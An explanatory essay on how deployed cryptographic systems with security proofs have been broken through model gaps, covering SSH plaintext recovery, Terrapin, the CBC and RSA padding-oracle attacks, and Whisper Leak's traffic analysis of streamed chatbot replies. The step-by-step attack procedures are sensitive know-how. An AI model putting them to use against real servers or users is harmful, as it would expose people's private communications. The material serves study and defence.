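# How attackers get around proven cryptography, and what that implies for proofs about AI systems

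## What does a cryptographic security proof promise, and what does it leave out?

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages private and detect tampering when an adversary can watch or control the channel. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have backed many of their designs with security proofs, which argue that any attacker of a defined kind who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard, such as factoring a very large number. Attackers have nonetheless broken deployed systems whose designs had valid proofs, often without attempting the hard problem. They timed a server's replies, read its error messages, found a coding mistake, or caused two machines to use an obsolete option. The difference between what a theorem covers and how a running system behaves also matters in AI safety, where some researchers prove theorems about idealized agents and hope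 that the results will hold for trained neural networks.

### Primitives, protocols and implementations

A primitive is a basic building block of cryptography. For example, the block cipher AES uses a secret key to turn a 128-bit block of data into another 128-bit block. The RSA function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert without a private key. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, points out that primitives on their own don't solve any problem people have. To send a file or log in to a bank, people need a protocol, which combines primitives and specifies what each party computes and sends. An implementation is the code and hardware that carries out the protocol.

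Most security proofs concern the middle layer, the protocol. Cryptographers assume the primitive is strong, try to show that the protocol is therefore secure, and usually leave out the code. The slides *Reconciling Provable Security and Practical Cryptography* point out that the proofs are about descriptions of algorithms, while attackers target executable code.

A protocol can be insecure even if it uses a good primitive. ECB mode, the simplest way to encrypt a long message with a block cipher, cuts the message into blocks and encrypts each one separately, so equal blocks always give equal ciphertext. Bellare and Rogaway, in their course text, imagine a missile command centre that uses ECB and only ever sends "fire" or "don't fire". An eavesdropper who records one ciphertext and then sees a launch can read every later message without learning anything about the key.

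### The guessing game

It is not obvious what "secure" should mean. Keeping the attacker from recovering the whole message is too weak a goal: if the message is a list of buy and sell orders, a single leaked bit is worth money. A list of all the things that must not leak would never end. Cryptographers therefore define security through a game, an approach that goes back to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's work of 1982. The version for an attacker who can choose what the victim encrypts, the chosen-plaintext game, runs like this:

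1. A challenger picks a random secret key and flips a coin to get a bit b, either 0 or 1. The attacker sees neither.
2. The attacker picks two messages of the same length, M₀ and M₁, and hands over both.
3. The challenger encrypts M₀ if b is 0 and M₁ if b is 1, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as its budget allows, choosing each pair in the light of the earlier answers. The key and b stay the same throughout.
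5. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's advantage is |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1/2 for an attacker who is always right. (Many texts, including Bellare and Rogaway's, double this number so that its maximum is 1.) A scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with practical computing time and a practical number of queries gets more than a negligible advantage.

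An attacker can win this game against ECB with one query. The attacker submits one message made of two different blocks and another made of two identical blocks, then checks whether the two halves of the ciphertext match. This gives the maximum advantage, however strong the underlying cipher is. An attacker can also win against any other scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext, which is why modern encryption uses fresh randomness or a counter.

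Real attackers can often do more than choose plaintexts. They can send a server altered ciphertexts and watch how it reacts. *Technical Perspective* (Pointcheval, 2023) notes that the server's reply may show whether a ciphertext was valid, or even what it contained. The chosen-ciphertext game accounts for this by giving the attacker a decryption oracle. An oracle is anything that answers an attacker's chosen queries, and this one decrypts any ciphertext except the challenge.

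Some schemes that provably pass the chosen-plaintext game can be broken once the attacker can also request decryptions. Several of them encrypt by combining each bit of the message with a bit of a random-looking stream, so flipping the last bit of the ciphertext flips the last bit of the message. The attacker flips that bit and asks for the decryption, which the rules allow because the result counts as a different ciphertext. Flipping the last bit of the decrypted message back then reveals which message the challenger encrypted.

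A proof in the stronger game can cover attacks that a scheme's designers did not foresee. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher published a chosen-ciphertext attack on PKCS#1, the widely used standard for encrypting with RSA. The attack did not work on OAEP, a rival method that Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had designed with a proof against chosen-ciphertext attackers, although Bellare says they had not thought of this particular attack. (Victor Shoup later found a gap in the OAEP proof, which other cryptographers closed for RSA.) The best argument for security proofs is that they cover every attack the game permits, including those nobody has thought to test.

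### What a reduction shows

Nobody knows how to prove outright that a practical cipher is unbreakable. Cryptographers instead use a reduction to prove that any way of breaking a protocol gives a way of breaking the primitive it is built on. Bellare describes the reduction as a wrapper. Given a program P that breaks the protocol, the proof supplies simple code to put around P, and the combination breaks the primitive. If no feasible program can break the primitive, then no feasible P can exist.

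Suppose a program recovers a random message from its ciphertext with probability p. An attacker can use it in the guessing game by submitting two random messages of equal length, M₀ and M₁, and passing the resulting ciphertext to the program. The attacker guesses 0 if the program outputs M₀ and 1 otherwise. If the challenger encrypted M₀, the guess is right with probability p. If the challenger encrypted M₁, the ciphertext contains no information about M₀, so the program outputs M₀ only by chance, with probability 1/N for N possible messages, and the guess is right with probability 1 − 1/N. The attacker's advantage is therefore (p − 1/N)/2. A program that recovers one 128-bit message in ten would give an advantage of about 0.05, which is very large by cryptographic standards. So any scheme that passes the game also resists message recovery, and nobody needs to examine message-recovery programs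 one by one.

The early theory stated such results in terms of "polynomial time" and "negligible probability", which gave engineers no numbers to work with, and it barely covered the block ciphers they used. Bellare and Rogaway set out to fix both problems with an approach they called practice-oriented provable security. They began after leaving graduate school at MIT for IBM, where colleagues worked as either theorists or practitioners but never both, as Rogaway (2016) recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*.

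One of its first results concerned CBC-MAC, a standard way of using a block cipher to compute a short tag that shows a message is genuine. Suppose an attacker sees tags on q messages, each m blocks long, made with a cipher whose blocks have n bits. The attacker's chance of forging a tag on a new message of that length exceeds the insecurity of the cipher by at most 2m²q²/2ⁿ. For AES and a billion messages of one kilobyte, m is 64, q is about 2³⁰ and n is 128, so the bound is about 2⁻⁵⁵, or roughly one in 36 quadrillion. For the older cipher DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the same formula gives about 2,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. This reflects a real weakness, since Bellare cites a known attack that forges tags after about 2ⁿᐟ² messages, or about four billion for DES.

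Every such theorem holds only if the primitive is as strong as assumed and the attacker does only what the game allows. Bellare himself calls the term "provable security" somewhat misleading and sometimes prefers "reductionist security". The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes go further in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. They consider the word "proof" inappropriate because most people outside a specialty take a proved theorem to be beyond question. Bellare also observes that the central step is probably choosing the model and definition, which involves no proof.

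### One line of the definition, and the attack behind it

Step 2 of the game requires two messages of the same length. Bellare and Rogaway's formal version enforces this with one line of pseudocode that makes the oracle return an error if the lengths differ. Without this rule, no ordinary scheme could meet the definition, because an attacker could submit a one-word message and a whole book, then tell from the size of the ciphertext which one was encrypted. The only complete remedy is to pad every message to the size of the longest, and hardly anyone will accept that overhead. Cryptographers therefore exempted length explicitly, and they kept the exemption as the definitions changed. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) compares the encryption of a message with the encryption of an equal number of zeros. In the current standard definition,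 as Rogaway gives it, a ciphertext is a fixed number of bits longer than its message.

Revealing the length of a message matters little for many uses, but it turned out to matter a good deal for chatbots. Chatbot services usually stream their answers, sending each token (a word or a piece of one) as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, encrypts each chunk of the stream, making it longer by a constant amount. Anyone on the network path can therefore see the length and arrival time of each chunk.

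*Whisper Leak*, by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether that list reveals what the user asked about. They assumed an attacker who can record traffic but not decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question and sent each phrasing 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added stray spaces to make every query unique, so that a provider's cache could not distort the timing. Then they trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and arrival times, holding back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing.

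McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. The best classifier reached 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models and more than 97% on 17. (They write that 17 models were above 98%, but their results table does not support this.) The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's Nova models. Size alone was usually enough. For example, on Mistral's large model, the same type of classifier scored 100.0% from sizes and 64.3% from timing. On a few models hosted by Microsoft, timing did about as well as size.

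The most alarming figures are projections, which call for more caution. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of those conversations with 100% precision on 17 of the models. They did not observe traffic in that proportion, and they say themselves that the projections should be interpreted conservatively. Their published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so "100%" means no false alarms among those. A single false alarm would have cut the projected precision to below 5%. The leak is real and large, but it is still unclear whether an eavesdropper could use it to monitor a whole population with almost no errors.

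After the researchers began warning providers in June 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed defences; others declined or never answered. None of the defences the study tried closes the leak. Adding random-length padding to each chunk lowered the attack's score on one GPT-4o-mini service from 97.5% to 92.9%. Injecting dummy packets lowered the score on another from 98.1% to 93.3%, but used two to three times the traffic. Sending tokens in batches of five helped a great deal on most models but very little on GPT-4o-mini. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) similarly concludes that a defence has to reshape the traffic as a whole, because its attacks combine sizes, timing and bursts.

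None of this contradicts any theorem about the encryption in TLS, because Whisper Leak uses only length and timing, which the security game leaves out. The game excludes length by an explicit rule, and it doesn't model time because the oracle answers every query in one step.

### Four ways for a proved system to fail

Koblitz and Menezes, in *Another look at security definitions*, complain that even elegant definitions miss many types of attack. There is a reason to expect real attacks to gather in the places that a definition misses. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* credits Brian Snow with the remark that proofs help adversaries, who learn from the theorem where not to spend their effort. Bellare's 1999 article already mentions every main route around a proof, and four names will serve for them:

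- A *model gap* exists when the real system does or reveals something that the security model leaves out. Whisper Leak exploits one, as did the attack on the remote-login protocol SSH that followed its security proof.
- In an *implementation gap* the code does something other than what the proved scheme prescribes. The scheme may call for a key drawn from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, for example, while a bug leaves the random-number generator with a few thousand.
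- A *usage gap* arises when people use the scheme outside the conditions that its proof requires, as when a developer repeats a nonce, a value that must occur only once with a given key.
- An *assumption failure* means that the supposedly hard problem turns out to be easier, so that a fast factoring method, say, would void every proof that rests on the difficulty of factoring.

If code computes all the right outputs but takes longer for some secret keys than for others, we count that as a model gap, because the scheme specifies outputs and the model leaves out time. Some real cases fall under more than one heading. Pointcheval describes research on how the email-encryption standard OpenPGP uses ElGamal, a public-key encryption scheme with a sound proof of security against chosen-plaintext attackers. The standard was vague enough for programmers to interpret it in incompatible ways, and attackers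 could exploit combinations of these interpretations. Separately, the decryption key was exposed through a side channel, meaning information that leaks through how a computation runs.

A system that doesn't meet the conditions of its security theorem isn't necessarily broken. Bellare makes this point about attacks that use timing and power measurements, which break some proven schemes but not others. Bellare also applies it to the assumptions behind a proof. If one turns out to be false, the reason for confidence is gone, but this doesn't necessarily give anyone an attack.

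## How was SSH broken after it had been proved secure?

SSH (Secure Shell) is the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines and move files between them. More than 15 million servers on the open internet run it. In 2002 three cryptographers proved that several modified versions of its encryption resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2009 another team published an attack that recovers plaintext from the version in everyday use and also applies to one of the versions proved secure. The two results are consistent because the attack depends on how a server behaves while a packet is still arriving, which the proof's security model left out.

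### What the 2002 proof covered

Before encryption, an SSH packet has four parts: a four-byte length field, which gives the number of bytes that follow it; a one-byte field for the amount of padding; the message; and at least four bytes of random padding, which bring the packet to a whole number of cipher blocks. The sender encrypts all four, including the length, which makes it harder for an eavesdropper to see where packets begin and end. The sender also computes an integrity tag over the unencrypted packet and a sequence number, and attaches the tag. The sequence number isn't sent. Each side counts packets itself, so if someone deletes, repeats or reorders one, the counts no longer match and the tag check fails.

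SSH originally used CBC mode, which mixes each block of plaintext with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. For the first block of a packet, SSH used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet. In February 2002 Wei Dai pointed out that an attacker who knows that block in advance and can choose plaintexts can tell which of two messages SSH encrypted.

*Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2004) proposed several repairs and proved them secure. One repair, SSH-$NPC, kept CBC mode but started every packet from a fresh random block, sent unencrypted. Another, SSH-CTR, used counter mode, in which the cipher encrypts a running counter and the sender combines the result with the message. The proofs use an extended chosen-ciphertext game whose oracles keep track of the sequence number from one query to the next.

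In this game, the decryption oracle takes a complete ciphertext and, in one indivisible step, returns either the message or a single error symbol. After the first error it returns only errors, which represents a closed connection. The model omits the length field. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) later drafted an internet standard for new SSH encryption methods, and assured implementers that the modified encryption would "provably resist" chosen-ciphertext attacks and several other kinds of attack.

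### How the length field gave plaintext away

A real server can't decrypt in one step. It doesn't know how long a packet is until it has decrypted the first block and read the length field, and it can't check the tag until the whole packet has arrived. The attacker, meanwhile, can deliver data in pieces as small as they like. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, built an attack from these facts:

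1. The attacker, who can read and alter traffic, records a ciphertext block C that hides something valuable, such as part of a password. The attacker also records B, the block before it.
2. When the connection is quiet, the attacker sends C to the server as if it were the start of a new packet.
3. The server decrypts C, reads the first 32 bits of the result as a packet length, and waits for that many bytes.
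4. The attacker sends random data one block at a time and counts the bytes. Once the server has enough, it checks the tag, finds it wrong and closes the connection with an error.
5. The count gives the attacker the length, which is 32 bits of what the server got by decrypting C.

One more step turns these bits into the original plaintext. D(C) is the raw output of the cipher on C, V is the last ciphertext block the server received before C, and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The original plaintext was B ⊕ D(C), while the server computed V ⊕ D(C). The attacker saw both V and B on the network, and can recover the original bits by combining them with the server's value using ⊕.

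In this pure form the attack always works, but it takes about 2²⁷ blocks on average, or two gigabytes, to trigger the error. OpenSSH, by far the most common SSH software at the time, checked the length first, which made the attack much less reliable. It returned an error for any length above 2¹⁸ bytes. A 32-bit number is that small only if its first 14 bits are zero, which happens by chance once in 2¹⁴ (16,384) attempts. If that error doesn't appear, the attacker knows those 14 bits. OpenSSH then checked that the packet would fill a whole number of blocks, which for a 16-byte block fixes the last four bits too. A random length passes both checks once in 2¹⁸ (262,144) attempts. The attacker can then carry on counting, for at most 2¹⁴ blocks, and recover all 32 bits, which a blind guess would get right only once in about four billion attempts. Blindly guessing just 14 bits would succeed as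 often as the attack recovers them, but the guesser couldn't tell which guesses were right.

Each failed attempt also ends the connection. The attack is most dangerous when a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password every time. An attacker who carefully times the injections can then recover 32 bits within about 16,400 connections. Albrecht and colleagues tested the attack on OpenSSH 4.7 in a virtual network. To save time, they first made the server's length check easier to pass, and the 32-bit attack then worked reliably. Against the unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but did not recover 32 bits in the time available.

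The tested software ran ordinary SSH, which no proof had covered. But SSH-$NPC, the proved CBC variant, would have been at least as vulnerable if someone had added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. It sends its starting block unencrypted, so the attacker can choose that block instead of waiting for a convenient one. An attacker can even win the guessing game against it every time. The attacker submits two messages that differ in their second block, which starts with zero in one message and with an acceptable packet length in the other. The attacker then replays the ciphertext so that the server treats this second block as the start of a new packet. The server either disconnects at once or waits for more data, and its reaction identifies the message.

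### A better model, and a patch that leaked time

Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, traced the problem to treating ciphertexts as "atomic" strings whose length the receiver already knows. They built a model in which the attacker can deliver ciphertext in fragments and the decrypted length field determines how much data the receiver waits for. In this model, they proved that SSH in counter mode is secure. A British government advisory had already recommended counter mode, which appeared to resist the 2009 attack, but the 2002 proof gave no assurance that it did.

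Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues generalised the fragment model in 2012. Their definition contained a mistake that allowed a trivial attack on any scheme, so no scheme could have met the definition. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found and corrected the mistake in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* in 2016.

The same team also scanned the internet twice, finding about 17 million SSH servers each time. In the first scan, 130,980 OpenSSH servers were still vulnerable to the 2009 attack, and 886,449 servers running Dropbear, a lightweight alternative, were vulnerable to a variant of it. About 20,000 more OpenSSH servers had a patch for the 2009 attack but were vulnerable to a new one.

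The patch in OpenSSH 5.2 was meant to make byte-counting useless. After any failure, the server kept reading until 2¹⁸ bytes had arrived, computed a tag over that much data, and only then disconnected. But the server still did more work when the length field passed its checks, because it computed a tag over the supposed packet and rejected it before computing a second tag over the full 2¹⁸ bytes. On the test machine this took about 1,500 microseconds, compared with about 880 when the length field failed a check. An attacker would see a clear delay about once in 2¹⁹ attempts and would learn 18 bits of plaintext from it. These timings were taken on the server itself, with no real network in between, which is the best case for an attacker. Albrecht and colleagues thought further tests unnecessary because one of them, Paterson, had already helped to measure far smaller differences remotely in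 Lucky 13, an earlier attack on TLS.

This second attack showed that the models left out timing. The 2009 paper had warned that a single error symbol does not hide where decryption failed if the stages take different amounts of time. Still, the attack defeated a home-made patch that no one had proved secure, and it did not affect counter mode, which had been proved secure in the fragment model.

### Terrapin

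By 2016 OpenSSH also offered newer modes. Some, called encrypt-then-MAC, computed the tag over the ciphertext. Others used the authenticated ciphers AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. The 2016 paper proved that all of these protect confidentiality and integrity even when the attacker delivers fragments. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) later showed that an attacker could delete messages from the start of an SSH connection that used encrypt-then-MAC or ChaCha20-Poly1305, without either side noticing.

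An SSH connection begins with an unencrypted handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. The server signs only some of the handshake messages, and the standard lets either side send "ignore" messages at any time. SSH counts handshake packets in its sequence numbers and doesn't reset the count when encryption starts. During the handshake, the attacker sends the client an extra "ignore" message, which puts the client's count one ahead of the server's. The attacker then removes the server's first encrypted message, so the counts agree again and every later tag check succeeds.

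Terrapin deletes the first encrypted message, which often lists the security extensions that the server supports, but it doesn't decrypt anything. Without that list, a client can fall back to weaker signature algorithms, and OpenSSH 9.5 leaves its defence against keystroke timing switched off. The researchers could also combine Terrapin with coding mistakes in AsyncSSH, a Python library, to log a victim into the attacker's account. In their scan of 15.2 million servers, 71.6% supported an affected encryption mode and 63.2% listed one as their first choice.

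The 2016 proofs assumed that the sequence numbers on both sides start at zero, as did the 2002 paper. Bäumer and colleagues note that readers of the 2016 paper couldn't see this assumption because the paper omitted the relevant pseudocode, which later appeared in Torben Hansen's doctoral thesis. Researchers had also analysed the handshake and the encrypted channel separately, whereas Terrapin uses the handshake to disturb the channel.

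*Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) has since added the missing power to the model by letting the attacker set either side's sequence number before traffic begins. It covers attackers who see only ciphertext, who also know the plaintext, or who choose the plaintext. The table combines its results with those of the earlier attacks, leaving out two modes based on the obsolete cipher RC4.

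| SSH mode | 2009 attack | Terrapin | 2026: sees ciphertext | 2026: knows plaintext | 2026: chooses plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBC, tag over plaintext | Broken | Resists | Secure | Secure | Insecure |
| Counter mode, tag over plaintext | Resists | Resists | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |
| CBC or counter mode, tag over ciphertext | Resists | Affected, often impractical | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
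| AES-GCM | Resists | Resists | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Resists | Broken | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |

The mode broken in 2009 does well here because the 2026 game tests only integrity. Schwenk and colleagues left out confidentiality to isolate Terrapin. Some of the attacks behind the "insecure" entries are also far from practical. The one on CBC mode succeeds about once in 2⁷² attempts. AES-GCM resists Terrapin because it keeps its own packet counter, but an implementation that derived this counter from the sequence number would be vulnerable.

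### Do such proofs mislead?

Koblitz and Menezes argue in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that a proof can create a false sense of security and discourage people from studying a protocol further. One of their examples is Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve and display a six-digit number for the owner to compare. Yehuda Lindell's 2009 security proof assumed that this number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in the Bluetooth standard it depended only on the first. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann attacked the protocol by replacing the second coordinate with zero. With 25% probability, both devices settled on a key of zero, which the attacker knew.

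Koblitz and Menezes also warn that changing a protocol to make a proof work can open side channels and other routes of attack outside the proof's model. SSH-$NPC is an example, because its random starting block removed the weakness Dai had found but would have given the 2009 attacker more control.

The best evidence in defense of security proofs also comes from SSH's history. Counter mode, the main remedy for the 2009 attack, was one of the repairs that Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre had proved secure in 2002. Writing out OpenSSH's modes for the 2016 proofs revealed an error in when the software checked tags. The main fix for Terrapin resets both sequence numbers to zero, which makes the proofs' assumption true. Koblitz and Menezes themselves accept that a proof rules out some attacks and lets testers concentrate on the rest. They also quote the cryptographer Jonathan Katz, who called it "snobbery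 at its purest" to reject such proofs for falling short of pure mathematics.

We think the defenders are right that the models improved, but each improvement for SSH came after an attack. The 2002 model followed Dai's attack, the 2010 model followed the 2009 attack, and the 2026 model followed Terrapin. Testers can use a proof to decide where to look only if its conditions are visible, and the condition that Terrapin violated was not visible.

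In *Provable Security in the Real World* (2011), Jean Paul Degabriele, Paterson and Watson value proofs in designing and analysing protocols, but stress that a protocol can still fall to attacks outside the scope of its analysis. The 2009 paper recommends studying how programmers have implemented a specification as well as the specification itself. The 2016 team did this by basing its proofs on OpenSSH's code for encrypting and decrypting packets. Terrapin still worked because it began in the handshake, which those proofs did not cover.

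## How do padding oracles decrypt messages without the key?

A padding oracle is a system that reveals, through an error message or its timing, whether a decrypted message was correctly padded. Each query gives the attacker only a yes or no about the format, which is less than SSH leaked in the 2009 attack, when attackers could read plaintext from how long a server waited for data. An attack published in 1998 uses these answers to fully decrypt messages encrypted with RSA, and one published in 2002 does the same for CBC mode. Programmers were still patching servers against both attacks decades later.

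### Decrypting CBC one byte at a time

The SSH attack relied on how a receiver decrypts CBC (cipher block chaining), and so does this one. With D again standing for the raw output of the cipher, each plaintext block Pᵢ comes from its own ciphertext block and the previous one:

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

An attacker without the key can't compute D but can change Cᵢ₋₁ in transit, and flipping any bit of Cᵢ₋₁ flips the same bit of Pᵢ.

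Messages rarely fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender pads them. In one common convention, the sender adds n bytes, each with the value n: 01, or 02 02, or 03 03 03. The receiver checks the padding and removes it. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed how to decrypt messages using a server that reveals only whether this check succeeded.

Suppose the attacker has recorded a 16-byte block C and the block before it, which ends in the byte 3A (each byte is written as two hexadecimal digits). The hidden plaintext ends in 65, the code for the letter "e". The last byte of D(C) is therefore 65 ⊕ 3A = 5F, which the attacker doesn't yet know.

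1. The attacker makes up a random block R and sends R followed by C. The server computes D(C) ⊕ R and checks the padding.
2. The attacker repeats this with different values for the last byte of R. Almost all of them cause a padding error. With 5E, the result ends in 5F ⊕ 5E = 01, which is valid one-byte padding, and the server reacts differently.
3. The attacker now knows that D(C) ends in 5E ⊕ 01 = 5F. Combining this with 3A, from the real preceding block, gives 65, or "e".
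4. For the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of R to 5F ⊕ 02 = 5D, which makes the result end in 02, and varies the second-to-last byte until the server accepts 02 02. The remaining bytes follow in the same way, from right to left.

Each byte takes at most 256 queries, so a 16-byte block takes at most about 16 × 256 = 4,096, and half that on average. Guessing the whole block at once would mean searching 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The attack takes far fewer guesses because the server's responses let the attacker check each byte separately.

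Step 2 can produce a false positive. If the second-to-last byte of the result is 02, the server will also accept a final 02, and an attacker who assumes the padding was 01 will compute the wrong byte. To rule this out, the attacker changes the second-to-last byte of R and queries the server again. Padding of 01 stays valid, but any longer padding breaks. Vaudenay's version instead changes bytes one at a time from the left, which reveals the padding's length and lets the attacker compute all the bytes in the padding positions at once.

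Some real systems came close to this ideal oracle. WTLS, the version of TLS for early mobile phones, sent padding warnings unencrypted and usually kept the session open. TLS 1.0 had separate errors for bad padding and a bad integrity tag, but it encrypted them, and either one ended the session. In 2003 Canvel and colleagues got around both obstacles. They told the encrypted errors apart by timing, because OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, computed the tag only if the padding was valid and so sent padding errors sooner. They made one guess per session by targeting programs that reconnect and resend a password, which also helped the SSH attackers.

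### Decrypting RSA with a million queries

In RSA key transport, used in SSL and the older TLS handshake, the client picks a secret and encrypts it with the server's public RSA key. Both sides then derive their session keys from that secret, so anyone who records the session and later decrypts the secret can read the whole session.

An RSA public key is a modulus n and an exponent e, and the ciphertext of a number m is c = mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. Before encrypting, the client formats the secret according to version 1.5 of the PKCS#1 standard: the bytes 00 02, at least eight random nonzero bytes, a 00 byte, and then the secret. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) assumes a server that reveals whether a decrypted message has this format.

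If n is k bytes long and B stands for 2⁸⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾, a message m that starts with the bytes 00 02 lies between 2B and 3B. RSA also lets anyone multiply an encrypted message without decrypting it. The attacker picks a number s and sends c·sᵉ mod n, which the server decrypts to s·m mod n. If the server accepts it, then s·m − rn lies between 2B and 3B for some whole number r, so m lies between (2B + rn)/s and (3B + rn)/s.

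A toy example in decimal shows how this narrows the range. Let n be 100,013, and let the server accept any number that starts with 002 when written with six digits, which means 2,000 to 2,999. The hidden message m is 2,450. The attacker tries multipliers s upwards from 34, since smaller ones (apart from 1) can't work. The server first accepts at s = 42, because 42 × 2,450 = 102,900, which leaves 2,887 after subtracting n. The attacker knows m is between 2,000 and 2,999, so 42m is between 84,000 and 125,958, and the server must have subtracted n exactly once. That puts 42m between 102,013 and 103,012, and m between 2,429 and 2,452. After nine queries, the attacker has reduced the possible messages from 1,000 to 24.

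With real keys, most of the queries go toward finding the first few numbers the oracle accepts. Bleichenbacher estimated that about one random number in 364,000 has the right format. Once a single interval remains, the attacker can choose multipliers that are far more likely to succeed, and each halving of the interval takes only about 11 queries. For a 1,024-bit key, the total is about 2²⁰, or a million queries. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. The attack can also forge signatures, because it performs the private-key operation on any number the attacker chooses.

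The attacker doesn't need to complete a handshake, because the server reacts to the badly formatted secret before the client has to prove it knows the secret. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers on Bleichenbacher's behalf. One checked only the PKCS format. Another made further checks but sent a different alert for each kind of failure, which still allowed the attack. Only the third got everything right.

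### Why the proofs did not prevent this

RSA encryption with PKCS#1 v1.5 padding had no proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attackers. Bleichenbacher notes that people often dismissed such attacks as theoretical because they imagined an attacker with a device that returns complete decryptions. But an attacker can decrypt a message by learning only one bit about each ciphertext they submit, namely whether it decrypts to a correctly padded message.

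CBC is the harder case, because a theorem did appear to cover it. *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) showed that, of the three common ways to combine encryption with an integrity tag, only encrypting first and then computing the tag over the ciphertext is safe with every secure cipher and every secure tag. SSL instead computed the tag over the message and then encrypted both.

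Krawczyk's counterexample to SSL's order of authenticating before encrypting is a reaction attack. Suppose the sender writes each 0 bit as 00 and each 1 bit as either 01 or 10, and then encrypts with a perfect stream cipher. An attacker flips both bits of one pair in the ciphertext. If the pair stood for 1, it still does, so the message and tag are unchanged and the receiver accepts. If it stood for 0, it becomes 11, which is invalid, and the receiver rejects the message. The attacker learns the bit by seeing whether the receiver accepts.

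However, he also proved that SSL's order is secure with CBC, and concluded that the implementations then in use were "safe". His theorem covers messages whose length is an exact multiple of the block length, with a tag one block long, so nothing needs padding. In his model, decryption returns either the message or a single symbol for "invalid". Real SSL and TLS add padding after computing the tag, so the tag doesn't protect the padding, and the server has to interpret the padding before it can find the tag. Decryption can therefore fail because of either invalid padding or an invalid tag, while the model has only one kind of failure.

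Vaudenay announced his attack in an informal session at CRYPTO 2001, where Krawczyk's paper also appeared. He points out that Krawczyk's proof gives the attacker no side-channel oracle, so the result might not hold if the attacker has one. His more dramatic example is HCBC, a variant of CBC that Bellare and three co-authors had proved secure against chosen-plaintext attackers. With a padding oracle, an attacker can recover part of HCBC's secret key, which the attack on ordinary CBC never does. Both cases are model gaps and contradict no theorem, because the proofs don't cover attackers with such an oracle.

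Krawczyk did call the CBC result fragile. He warned that a harmless-looking encoding of the plaintext can make the encryption insecure, and mentioned padding as a common reason for such encodings. But a reader who wanted to know whether SSL was secure would have found the word "safe" in the abstract.

### Patching CBC

Later versions of TLS required servers to send the same error for bad padding and a bad tag, and to take essentially the same time for both. A server therefore had to compute a tag even when the padding was invalid. But invalid padding left the server unable to tell where the message ended, so the standards for TLS 1.1 and 1.2 recommended computing the tag as if there were no padding. This left a small timing difference, which the standards described as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

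AlFardan and Paterson (2013), in *Lucky Thirteen*, exploited it. The hash functions behind TLS tags process data in 64-byte chunks, and the time they take jumps when the input grows from 55 to 56 bytes. The input consists of 13 bytes of header information followed by the message. The attacker sends a ciphertext that decrypts to 64 bytes and ends with the target block. With a 20-byte tag, there are three possibilities. (TLS writes one byte of padding as 00 and two as 01 01.)

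| End of the decrypted text | Bytes the server hashes | Runs of the hash function's core |
|---|---|---|
| No valid padding | 13 + 44 = 57 | 5 |
| One byte of padding (00) | 13 + 43 = 56 | 5 |
| Two or more bytes (01 01 and so on) | At most 13 + 42 = 55 | 4 |

A slightly faster error therefore means that the text probably ends in 01 01. The attacker tries up to 2¹⁶ combinations of the last two bytes to find this case, then at most 256 values for each remaining byte, as in Vaudenay's attack. The timing difference is less than a microsecond, so the attacker must repeat each try to average out the noise. Recovering one block from OpenSSL took about 8 million (2²³) sessions from a machine on the same local network. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that malicious code in the victim's browser could reduce this to about 8,000 sessions per byte of a login cookie.

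Two years earlier, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton had proved TLS's CBC mode secure in a model that did include padding. Their proof assumed that an attacker can't tell why decryption failed. AlFardan and Paterson explain that implementations broke this assumption even when they followed the official advice. Unlike the hidden assumption behind Terrapin, this one was stated explicitly, and Paterson helped write both the proof and the attack. It was still hard to meet. Alfredo Pironti and colleagues had independently noticed effectively the same timing difference in 2012 and dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

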